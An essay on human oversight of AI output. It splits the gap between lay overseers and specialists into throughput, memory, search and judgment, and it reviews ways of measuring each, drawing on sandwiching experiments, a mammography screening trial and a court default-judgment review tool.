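# Splitting the human–AI gap in oversight into what tools can close and what needs judgment

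## What the gap is and why it is divided into four parts

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, the overseer, decides whether an AI system's output or action is correct and acceptable. Overseers include doctors who sign off AI-drafted diagnoses and engineers who accept AI-written code into a product. Overseers increasingly have to judge work that they could not have done themselves and cannot check in full. Researchers in psychology, engineering and AI safety have tried to find out how much this reduces overseers' accuracy, which tools restore some of it, and how much still depends on the overseer's own judgment.

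Suppose a reviewer at a national health service receives a 200-page AI-written analysis on Wednesday morning. It concludes that the service should pay for a new blood-pressure drug, based on about 300 studies and a statistical model of how many strokes the drug would prevent. The reviewer trained as a pharmacist and could not have built the model, and just reading the studies would take her months. She has until Friday evening to approve the analysis or send it back.

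She is far behind the AI system at producing such work, but she may not be bad at checking it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished grid in a minute or two, and someone who could not find the prime factors of a long number can check them by multiplying them together. Conversely, a health economist who has built dozens of these models could have written the analysis herself, but would still pass a bad one if she had only an hour to check it. Oversight depends on checking, so an AI system can outproduce its overseer by any margin without harming oversight, provided that she can tell its good work from its bad.

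The gap here means the difference in checking accuracy between an unaided overseer and a trusted reference, such as specialists with ample time. Suppose a panel of health economists, with a month for each report, makes the right decision on 95 reports in 100, and reviewers like the pharmacist, with three days, make it on 70. The gap is then 25 percentage points.

### Four ways to miss an error

Quite different failings could lie behind those 25 points.

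Throughput is how much material an overseer can examine in the time available. The reviewer gets through 90 pages by Friday. A table on page 140 gives the drug's monthly price where the model needs the yearly one. She would have noticed the error at once, but she never reaches that page. She could instead sample pages from the whole document, which would probably catch a mistake that recurs throughout but miss one that occurs only once.

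Memory is how much of the relevant material an overseer can hold in mind and recall when it matters. Suppose she reads on page 12 that a drug's main trial excluded patients over 80, and a day later reads on page 85 an estimate of how many strokes the drug would prevent in patients over 80. Each page looks fine by itself. She can see the contradiction only if she has both pages in mind, and reading faster does not help with that.

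Search is finding the facts, passages or cases that bear on a decision. Suppose a medical journal has since published a correction that halves the drug's effect in one of the trials. The 200 pages don't mention it. Any pharmacist who saw the correction would understand it, but she doesn't know it exists and nothing in the pages looks wrong, so she reasons soundly from outdated evidence.

Judgment is deciding what is relevant, what the evidence shows, what is wanted, and whether an aid can be trusted in this case. An overseer who is short of judgment decides wrongly even when she has everything else she needs. Suppose the reviewer has a month, an index of every cross-reference, and the correction. She still has to decide whether trials that measured blood pressure for twelve weeks support a prediction about strokes over ten years for these patients. She also has to decide whether the health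 service wants the most health for its money or wants to favour people who have no other treatment. If a software tool marks a paragraph on page 60 as doubtful, she has to decide whether the tool is right.

Keeping these apart helps in choosing a remedy. A good summary may help an overseer who ran out of time, but it won't help one who had the trial in front of her and misread it. Someone who sees only the 25-point total can't tell whether a summary would help, and may buy the wrong tool or conclude too early that people cannot oversee the system at all.

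### Where the division comes from

The idea of dividing mental work between people and machines is older than the field of AI. In 1951 ten psychologists wrote a research plan, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, for the American board that was developing air-navigation equipment. They wanted to know which air-traffic control jobs should go to people and which to machines. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) answered in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* with 11 statements, which engineers came to call the Fitts list.

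| People appeared better at | Machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
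| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Throughput is on the machines' side of the list. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that a person using his highest abilities is essentially a one-channel computer, able to attend to only one problem at a time. The only remedy they saw was to add more people. Judgment is on the human side, and so is recalling relevant facts from a large store, which covers much of the memory and search that a reviewer needs. Machines at the time were poor at the selective, long-term storage that an unusual problem requires. Anyone drawing up the list now would move recall to the machines' side.

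The same chapter also makes memory and judgment hard to separate. Fitts and colleagues attribute judgment "in large part" to the human ability to store experience and recall the relevant piece of it. Their example is a controller who handles an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar ones he has seen or heard about. If they were right, some of the pharmacist's apparent errors of judgment come from having too few cases to compare, and her judgment would seem to improve if a tool found her five earlier reviews of similar drugs. An experimenter can find out which part an error belongs to only by supplying the missing help and seeing whether the error goes away. The experimenter can then calculate the size of each part by subtracting one accuracy from another.

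J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and early advocate of interactive computing, approached the division by studying his own work. He had found no study that tracked a scientist's mental work as factory engineers tracked manual work, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Obtaining information took much longer than digesting it. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but each experimenter had measured the speech-to-noise ratio differently. He spent several hours calculating comparable results, then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

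This is thin evidence. He studied only himself, and he called the sampling inadequate. Record-keeping threatened to take up the time he needed for the work he was recording, so he kept less detailed records than he had planned. He hoped his pattern was untypical but feared it wasn't. He was also doing his own research, at a time when plotting a graph took hours. The work of checking someone else's finished analysis in 2026 may divide up quite differently.

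Suppose, though, that 85 per cent were typical of overseers. Of the reviewer's 24 working hours, about 20 would go on preparation and fewer than four on deciding anything. Tools that took over all of the preparation would let her decide on nearly seven reports in the time that one takes her now (1 divided by 0.15). Tools that halved it would let her decide on about 1.7. These gains are in speed. The 85 per cent is a share of time, not of errors, so it doesn't show that tools can close 85 per cent of the gap. An overseer may gather material for 20 hours and then go wrong in the last ten minutes. Licklider, who had spent years studying hearing, needed only a few seconds to judge his six curves, whereas a novice might have stared at them all afternoon.

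Another of Licklider's remarks bears more directly on accuracy. He admitted that what he chose to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. An overseer in that position checks the sums and references because they are quick to check, and leaves the model's central assumption untested because testing it would take a week. Lack of time then shortens her review and also keeps her from the questions on which her judgment would have mattered most.

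Licklider based his plan for sharing the work on his record. People would set goals, frame hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He expected that in many operations the two contributions would blend until nobody could separate them neatly. He also expected the division to change over time, and thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does.

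### The objection that abilities are not fixed

Designers eagerly adopted the Fitts list, but many human-factors theorists came to regard it as a mistake. Dekker and Woods (2002) made the main objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, whose title plays on the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that dividing tasks between people and machines cannot work as a method, because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They also rejected the "false idea" that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. If they are right, nobody can give the throughput part of a reviewer's job to a machine and expect her judgment to stay the same.

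Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues pointed out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that automating one subtask redistributes the rest and makes people and machines depend on each other in new ways. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that replacing a person with a machine works only where the parts of a system do not interact, and that in human work they nearly always do. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Before every operation, the teams had to go through an elaborate routine of plugging in, labelling and zeroing channels to get what they came to call the "normal" screen, on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

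Something similar would happen to the pharmacist. An AI-written summary would save her a day of reading, but she would then have to judge whether it was faithful, and she would miss the stray details she would have picked up by doing the reading herself. The tool would increase her throughput, but it would also change the demands on her memory and add to the demands on her judgment.

Hollnagel and Dekker also recall the ironies of automation that the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, often without adequate support. They also ask the operator to monitor a system installed because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator can. Fitts and his co-authors had anticipated part of this problem. They thought people were generally poor monitors and proposed that machines should monitor people.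 The chairman of their committee noted in his foreword that this view was open to question.

Dekker and Woods are right about fixed abilities, so the four parts cannot serve as a permanent table of what people can and cannot do. They can still serve as a measurement for one task, one group of overseers and one date, such as these pharmacists reviewing drug analyses of this length with this search tool this year. The experimenter scores the whole decision that the reviewer makes with her tool, so the score already includes the effect of any new work the tool creates. If a summary saves her ten hours but also leads her to a false conclusion, her accuracy reflects both. The throughput part is the amount by which accuracy rose when these people got more material read in the same time. This definition does not assume that throughput is a separate faculty in the reviewer, unaffected by the other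 parts. Because the parts interact, their sizes may depend on the order in which she receives the tools.

How work should be divided between people and machines depends on the date as much as on the task, as the psychologists of 1951 recognised. They wrote of "present-day machines", admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and warned that they "cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, pointed to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, to statistical predictions that competed with human judgment, and to computers that beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. By 1962 Fitts himself was criticising the list, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He added that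 if psychologists understood how a person performs some function, engineers could presumably build a machine to perform it, so a failure to build one only shows how much psychologists have yet to learn. On that view, the work left to human judgment is partly work that nobody has yet specified well enough to give to a machine, and its share should shrink over time.

De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list as a rough approximation that captures the main regularity of automation: designers automate what machines do better. They also fairly object that theories treating person and machine as one inseparable team are hard to test and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together", which is a good question for someone designing a workplace. But the reviewer, or whoever buys her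 tools, needs to know whether a better search engine would have caught the error.

A dated measurement does not capture slow changes in the overseers well. Fitts and his colleagues warned that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some of his skill at flying by hand. An afternoon's experiment measures a tool's effect on people who have not yet adapted to it, but a reviewer who has relied on AI summaries for a year may no longer read a trial report as she did in the first week. Her old results would not include that change, so someone has to test her again with and without the tool.

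## How to measure each part

To find out which tools would help reviewers like the pharmacist, the health service would need a set of reports whose errors it already knows. It would then have to score the reviewers without help, with each tool, and with each combination of tools, and score specialists on the same reports. A fault in any of these scores would distort the estimated sizes of the parts of the gap.

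### Choosing the reports and scoring people without help

Say the service collects 200 old reports and asks whether each one has a serious error in the trial evidence, the costs or the stroke model, or is sound. Someone guessing among these four answers will be right about a quarter of the time. The reports should resemble the reviewers' ordinary work in length and difficulty. A fair number should be sound, because reviewers also have to pass good reports.

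Specialists should confirm that each question has one clear answer. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied laypeople checking an AI system's answers about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. They had experts in each field verify the answer key. They also arranged the 48 two-option questions so that "A" was correct for exactly half of those the AI got right and half of those it got wrong, which meant that habitually choosing "A" gave participants no advantage.

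A small spot check of the key gives less assurance than it seems to. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second check of 40 items found no disagreements, but the true rate of disagreement could still have been as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. When a check finds no disagreements, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of items, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items.

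Over-strict scoring can make a gap appear where none exists. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared a strict automatic scorer with one that judged content. Human raters examined 215 answers that only the strict scorer had marked wrong, and judged 98.1% of them correct. These were language models' answers, but a reviewer who writes "price table" where the key has "costs" would lose marks in the same way. The raters needed checking too. Among answers that both scorers had marked wrong, two raters accepted 1 of 23 and 0 of 26, while a third accepted 12 of 27.

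The next score to measure is that of reviewers without tools. It means little unless the experimenter records the conditions, especially the time allowed. Pharmacists who score 50% with three days and no internet have a different problem from those who score 50% with an hour and a search engine. Researchers often leave out the time limit. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) covered 101 reports on tests of AI systems that answer questions about images. Only 49 of them reported how people did on the same test, 47 of those gave a numerical score, and only one stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, researchers should report the number of people, their qualifications, how the experimenters recruited them and what resources they could use.

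Reviewers remember reports they have seen, so each reviewer should see a given report only once. The experimenter can rotate the reports among the conditions so that no tool is tested on easier reports than the others.

The specialists who supply the reference must also answer before they see any of the AI's output, or their answers will drift towards the AI's. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 expert raters from universities in Taiwan scored teaching videos on their own, then again with an AI's ratings in view. The experimenters used the first round as the AI-free reference, dropping the highest and lowest score for each item and averaging the rest.

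### The share of the gap closed

With these scores in hand, the experimenter can calculate how much of the gap a tool closes:

share closed = (aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) ÷ (reference accuracy − unaided accuracy)

If reviewers score 50% unaided and 70% with a tool, and specialists score 90%, the tool has closed 20 points of a 40-point gap, a share of 0.5. A share of 0 means the tool made no difference, a share of 1 means it brought the reviewers up to the specialists' level, and a negative share means the reviewers did better without it.

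Researchers who train strong AI models on a weaker model's answers use the same fraction. They call it the performance gap recovered, a measure that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) takes from work by Burns and colleagues in 2023. The fraction can mislead when the weak model's score is close to the supposed ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the weak model beats that ceiling, which happened in one test with scores of 89.4% and 89.1%. In another test the two scores were 11.6% and 12.6%, so a gain of half a percentage point would have counted as closing half the gap. Reports that quote the fraction should therefore also give the raw scores.

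### Dividing the gain among several tools

This example uses invented numbers. The health service tries three aids, none of which includes an opinion on the report. The first is more time (T), which directly eases the limit on throughput. The second is a memory aid (M), an index that lists, for each page, the other pages about the same trial or group of patients. The third is a search tool (S) that covers medical journals and their corrections. Unaided reviewers score 50% and specialists with ample time score 90%, so the gap is 40 points.

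| Aids given | Accuracy | Gain over unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
| T | 56% | 6 |
| M | 54% | 4 |
| S | 58% | 8 |
| T + M | 64% | 14 |
| T + S | 66% | 16 |
| M + S | 62% | 12 |
| T + M + S | 74% | 24 |

Extra time, the index and the search tool together close 24 of the 40 points, or 60%. It is less clear how much each contributes, because the effect of extra time depends on when it is added. It adds 6 points when given first, but 12 when given to reviewers who already have the index and the search tool, raising their accuracy from 62% to 74%. Perhaps an index is of little use to someone with no time to follow its links. An experimenter who tested only one order could therefore attribute either 6 or 12 points of the gap to throughput, even with sound data.

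The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Three aids can arrive in six orders:

| Order | T adds | M adds | S adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, M, S | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| T, S, M | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| M, T, S | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| M, S, T | 12 | 4 | 8 |
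| S, T, M | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| S, M, T | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The averages add up to the full 24 points. The other 16 points of the 40-point gap remain when the reviewers have everything.

The parts can be calculated without listing every order. Extra time comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other aids. Its part is therefore (1/3 × 6) + (1/6 × 10) + (1/6 × 8) + (1/3 × 12) = 9. With *n* aids, the weight on the gain from adding one aid to a particular set of *k* others is k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method to economists, who often have to divide an outcome among causes that interact. They point out that it is the only division in which the parts sum to the total, the order of the inputs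 makes no difference, an input that never changes the outcome gets nothing, and scaling or adding outcomes scales or adds the parts in the same way.

The Shapley average splits the bonus from combining two aids equally between them. Time and the index add 6 and 4 points separately but 14 together, a bonus of 4. Time and search have a bonus of 2, and the index and search have none. Time therefore gets its own 6 points plus half of each bonus it helps produce, or 6 + 2 + 1 = 9.

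The equal split is a convention, and nothing in the data shows that half of the bonus belongs to the index. It is fair for describing a gap, but a buyer may need a different number. If the reviewers already have the extra time and the index, the search tool is worth 10 points to them, and its average of 9 is irrelevant.

Each added aid also doubles the number of conditions the method needs. Three aids need eight conditions, four need 16 and five need 32, although Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping inputs to keep the number down. With 200 reviews in each of the eight conditions, each score would be uncertain by about seven points either way, and each averaged part by about five. An experiment of that size would be too small to distinguish a part of 9 points from a part of 6. Getting a single score to within two points takes about 2,300 reviews per condition.

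### Adding the AI's verdict

Suppose the service now also shows reviewers the AI's verdict on whether and where the report is wrong. The AI is right on 80% of the reports.

| | Three aids | Three aids and the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the AI is right (80 reports in 100) | 80% | 97% |
| Accuracy where the AI is wrong (20 reports in 100) | 50% | 22% |
| Accuracy on all reports | 74% | 82% |

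When reviewers can see the AI's verdict, overall accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, so the share of the gap closed rises from 60% to 80%. The second row shows the correction rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer gets right. It falls by more than half. In 1,000 reports the AI makes 200 errors, and reviewers catch 44 of them when they can see its verdict, down from 100 when they couldn't.

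The gap looks smaller because the reviewers now agree with the AI more often, and the AI is usually right. A reviewer who copied every verdict without opening a report would score 80% and close three-quarters of the gap, but would catch none of the AI's errors. The results of any such test should therefore include the AI's own score. Reviewers who see the verdict score 2 points higher than the AI alone, because in 1,000 reports they correct 44 of its errors and introduce 24 of their own.

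With the verdict, reviewers make 136 fewer mistakes on reports the AI gets right and 56 more on reports it gets wrong. If a mistake of the second kind does more than about two and a half times as much damage as one of the first, the service was better off without the verdict, at 74%. That could easily be the case when the AI's errors are rare but large.

Real experiments have shown that a total can hide such movements. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), explanations of an AI's answers often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, with little net change. An average over people can mislead too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) separated participants who scored below the AI's 58% from those who matched or beat it, because copying the AI would help the first group and hurt the second.

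Measuring the correction rate takes far more items than measuring overall accuracy, because only the AI's errors count towards it. A test with 100 reports contains 20 AI errors, so a correction rate of 50% is uncertain by about 22 points either way. An experimenter can add more items that the AI gets wrong, but then the AI is less reliable in the test than at work, and people may trust it less. Recchia and colleagues describe this trade-off in earlier experiments, where an AI argued for the wrong answer half the time. Such experiments measure responses to right and wrong AI answers equally well, but they don't test how people treat an AI they know is usually right. Recchia and colleagues chose questions for their own main study on which the AI was right three times in four.

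### Finding out what the remainder consists of

It is tempting to call the 16 points that the three aids left open "judgment". They may have a duller explanation.

The tools may be poor. If the search tool misses half of the published corrections, a better search tool would close some of the remainder. The experimenter can check by giving reviewers the exact passage that bears on the decision, without comment. If their accuracy rises sharply, the search part was larger than 9 points.

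The reviewers may also use good tools badly. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 points, yet they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have, so the same tool could have raised their accuracy further. A fair test would be to train the reviewers on separate practice reports, tell them how they did, and score them again on new ones. If their score rose from 74% to 82%, lack of training would account for half of the remaining gap. Knowing how far to trust an aid is a form of judgment, so a result like that would show that some judgment can be taught.

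Errors in the answer key can have a large effect on the remainder, especially when the specialists who set the reference also wrote the key. Suppose they were wrong about 4 reports in 100 on which the reviewers were right. The reviewers' true score is then 78% instead of 74%, and the specialists' is 86% instead of 90%, so the remainder falls from 16 points to 8. To find such errors, the experimenter can send disputed reports to a fresh panel without saying whose answer is whose. The panel should also see a sample of undisputed reports, since reviewers and specialists can share a mistake.

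The most informative follow-up is to give specialists the same tools and time as the reviewers. If the specialists score 88%, the tools and time are good enough for someone who knows the subject, and most of the remaining gap comes from what the reviewers know or how they decide. If the specialists score only 76%, their expertise makes little difference under those conditions, and the service should re-examine the tools and the deadline.

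Some of the remainder may be disagreement over values. The pharmacist might reject a report because it ignores patients with no other treatment, while the specialists pass it because the drug is good value for money. The experimenter can reveal such disagreements by asking everyone to record what the evidence shows separately from what the service should do. If people agree on the evidence but differ on the recommendation, the experimenter can state the service's priorities and run the test again. If the difference disappears, the reviewers were missing an instruction. If it persists, the question may have no single right answer, and the experimenter should leave it out of the score.

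Whatever survives all this is a reasonable estimate of missing judgment, for these reviewers and these reports.

### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers arrived at much the same procedure from a different concern. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem they call scalable oversight. No such systems existed in 2021, but Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to practice supervising them. Researchers would choose a task on which a model is better than laypeople but worse than specialists, so that the model is sandwiched between the two. The laypeople would try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who would only grade the final result. For example, people with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a medical book.

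Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test at the AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified the design by letting the laypeople chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using published answer keys instead of specialists. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes for each question. All questions had four options. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 with no outside help.

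| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Reference | 90% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |

People with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone, which is called complementarity. The shares in the last row follow from the formula, but they are less certain than they look. The 90% for MMLU was an earlier paper's guess at what a committee of experts would score, and if the true figure were 85%, the share would be 65%. Bowman and colleagues also dropped two of their ten participants because sandwiching requires people who perform worse than the model. Those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, far above the others. Including them would have made the unaided averages about 63% and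 57%, and both gaps would have been smaller.

The two tasks also measure different parts of the gap. The QuALITY reference comes from people who read the same stories without the time limit, so the limit created most of that gap, which is largely a matter of throughput. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text, but found it less helpful on questions of interpretation. On MMLU, they lacked knowledge and could check the model's claims only by questioning it further. Their confidence rose from 54% to 80%, ahead of their accuracy. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

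Bowman and colleagues also noted that they told participants the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman system could expect. Accuracy hardly changed, though, between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The researchers did not think their results justified using the method for high-stakes decisions.

To explain how people beat the model, Recchia and colleagues suggest that they often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't. Participants said that they cross-examined the model, for instance by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately. But in the MMLU transcripts, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for wrong answers), and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the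 same pattern, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8, according to the longer version of the paper (2025). On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference. Participants couldn't have relied on their own knowledge there, because the questions were about a story they hadn't read.

The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people ask more about hard questions and still get more of them wrong, however carefully they check. Simple arithmetic makes the suggestion more plausible. Suppose a participant either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2% unaided, she has to know roughly 43% of the answers. If she answers those questions herself and copies the model on the rest, and the model is right on 57.2% of the rest, she scores 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed.

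The match is partly luck, since the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. But it shows that someone could gain 18 points on MMLU without ever spotting a mistake by the model. This participant's correction rate falls even as her accuracy rises, because on questions the model gets wrong, she is right only when she already knew the answer (43% of the time, compared with 57% if she had worked alone). The same arithmetic for QuALITY gives 72%, almost five points below the observed score, which fits with participants having checked the quotations.

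As models improve, fewer of their errors will be on questions whose answers a layperson knows, and the strategy will stop working. Recchia and colleagues want researchers to show that an oversight method beats simply deferring to the AI. In their own two experiments, they found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tried.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but lack the expertise to specify it or check the result, and compares what they get from the model with what experts get.

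### When no human reference exists

Sandwiching works only while some group of people is reliably better than the model. Without such a group, there is no reference score for calculating what share of the gap was closed.

Another AI system makes a poor answer key. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of faked legal evidence, people and four AI models judged 999 images. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Agreement among the four models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges. If the models served as the answer key, a person who caught an error they all shared would be marked wrong.

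The choice of AI judge also changes the result. *One note in three* (2026) used AI reviewers to count errors in medical notes written by AI scribes. One reviewer found roughly twice the error rate that an equally strict reviewer from a different model family found, and the paper concludes that neither figure is the true one. The clean second check of 40 items in *We Fixed the Scorer First* has the same weakness, because the second checker was also a model. The paper calls the result a second model's agreement rather than verification.

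Planted errors are a better substitute. The health service can change a yearly price in a report to a monthly one, and it then knows what the overseer should correct. In the second round of *EduPanel*, the experimenters replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them that anyone had altered its scores. Planting errors gives a correction rate without a specialist judging each case. The rate probably overstates how well overseers catch real errors, since people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

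Some judgments can also be checked against later events. A reviewer could judge a 2016 forecast of strokes using only what was known in 2016, and the experimenter could compare her decision with what happened. Chance can make a good forecast fail or a bad one come true, so this takes many cases. Experimenters could also measure how fast the correction rate falls as tasks get harder, using tasks that specialists can still mark. Extrapolating to tasks nobody can mark is guesswork, but the measurements would at least show whether the overseers' performance was already declining.

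Experimenters can also create a gap by withholding material, as the five-minute limit on QuALITY did. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the stories altogether, and judges who saw only the excerpts chosen by two debaters still reached 84% accuracy. Anyone who reads the whole story can supply the right answer, so the reference answers stay reliable however good the AI becomes. But a gap made this way consists mostly of throughput and search. It is useful for testing tools that help with those two, but not for learning whether a layperson can judge a specialist's reasoning.

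## Tools for throughput and memory

Throughput is the easiest part of the gap to close with money. The health service could put a second reviewer on the drug analysis, and two people reading 90 pages each would get through nearly all of it by Friday. But then neither reviewer would remember the whole document. If one reads that the main trial excluded patients over 80, and the other reads the estimate for patients over 80, each will approve her half without noticing the contradiction. When two people share a document, there is about a 50% chance that a contradiction between two random pages will be split between reviewers. With four people, the chance is about 75%.

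Sampling takes less work. Suppose the pharmacist works alone and checks 60 of the 200 pages, chosen at random. If a mistake recurs on ten pages, she has a 97% chance of finding it. If it occurs on only one page, like the wrong price on page 140, her chance is 30%.

### Sorting the cases first

Software can also look at everything and rank it, so that people spend their time where a problem seems most likely. A trial called MASAI tested this in Swedish breast screening, where the standard procedure is for two radiologists to read every mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as described in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.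 The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. That cut corresponds to roughly one mammogram in eight going to two readers.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026), which gives the trial's final results, therefore counts interval cancers, the ones that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software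 and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial only had to show that the software did not make the rate more than 20% worse, and it met that test. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. The radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

So the Swedish programme could cut its reading by nearly half with no measurable loss. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the sorting, because the software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

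A sorter can only direct attention to problems that it ranks highly. In *Performance across different versions*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but did not improve the second, which was 44.5%. The cancers that people had missed were therefore also the ones the software was least likely to send to a second reader. MASAI reduced this risk by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Anyone who copies the design to oversee an AI system should think hard before dropping that human reading, especially because sorting changes which cases people see and how alert they stay.

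### Extracting the points to check

Software can also save reading by pulling out the few passages on which a decision depends. When someone who is sued does not respond, an American court can rule for the other side without a trial, which is called a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. They spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against some 55 pages of filings. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

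Their tool handles each requirement separately. It retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to matter, and a language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the relevant quotations and tables. A program then discards any that it cannot find in the original filings. The model uses the rest to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the quotations. This goes beyond evidence-only assistance, since reviewers see the AI's verdict as well as its sources.

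To test it, Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The students used the tool in half of the reviews. The last two rows below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded rates.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
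| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 140 | 75 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The students caught only about eight more defects with the tool, and six of those concerned a single requirement, that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did. They rejected nine of the 11 cases with the most serious defects with the tool, and eight without it. The tool would therefore help a court that worries mainly about unjust judgments less than the rise in accuracy suggests. But the unaided students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff get, and they rejected far more bad cases than the court had, so the tool might add more to a four-minute review.

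The AI alone was right on about 93% of requirements. Students with the tool beat it by roughly a point, which could be chance. They corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some on requirements that unaided students had got right. They gained more from the AI's correct advice than they lost through this overreliance.

The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for a particular fact. On the requirement to document how much the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, errors fell by 62% and time by 30%. Checking the chain of title, meaning who had owned the debt since then, takes more reasoning, and students caught three of six defects with the tool and three without it. Six defects are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if the tool improved throughput and search but not judgment.

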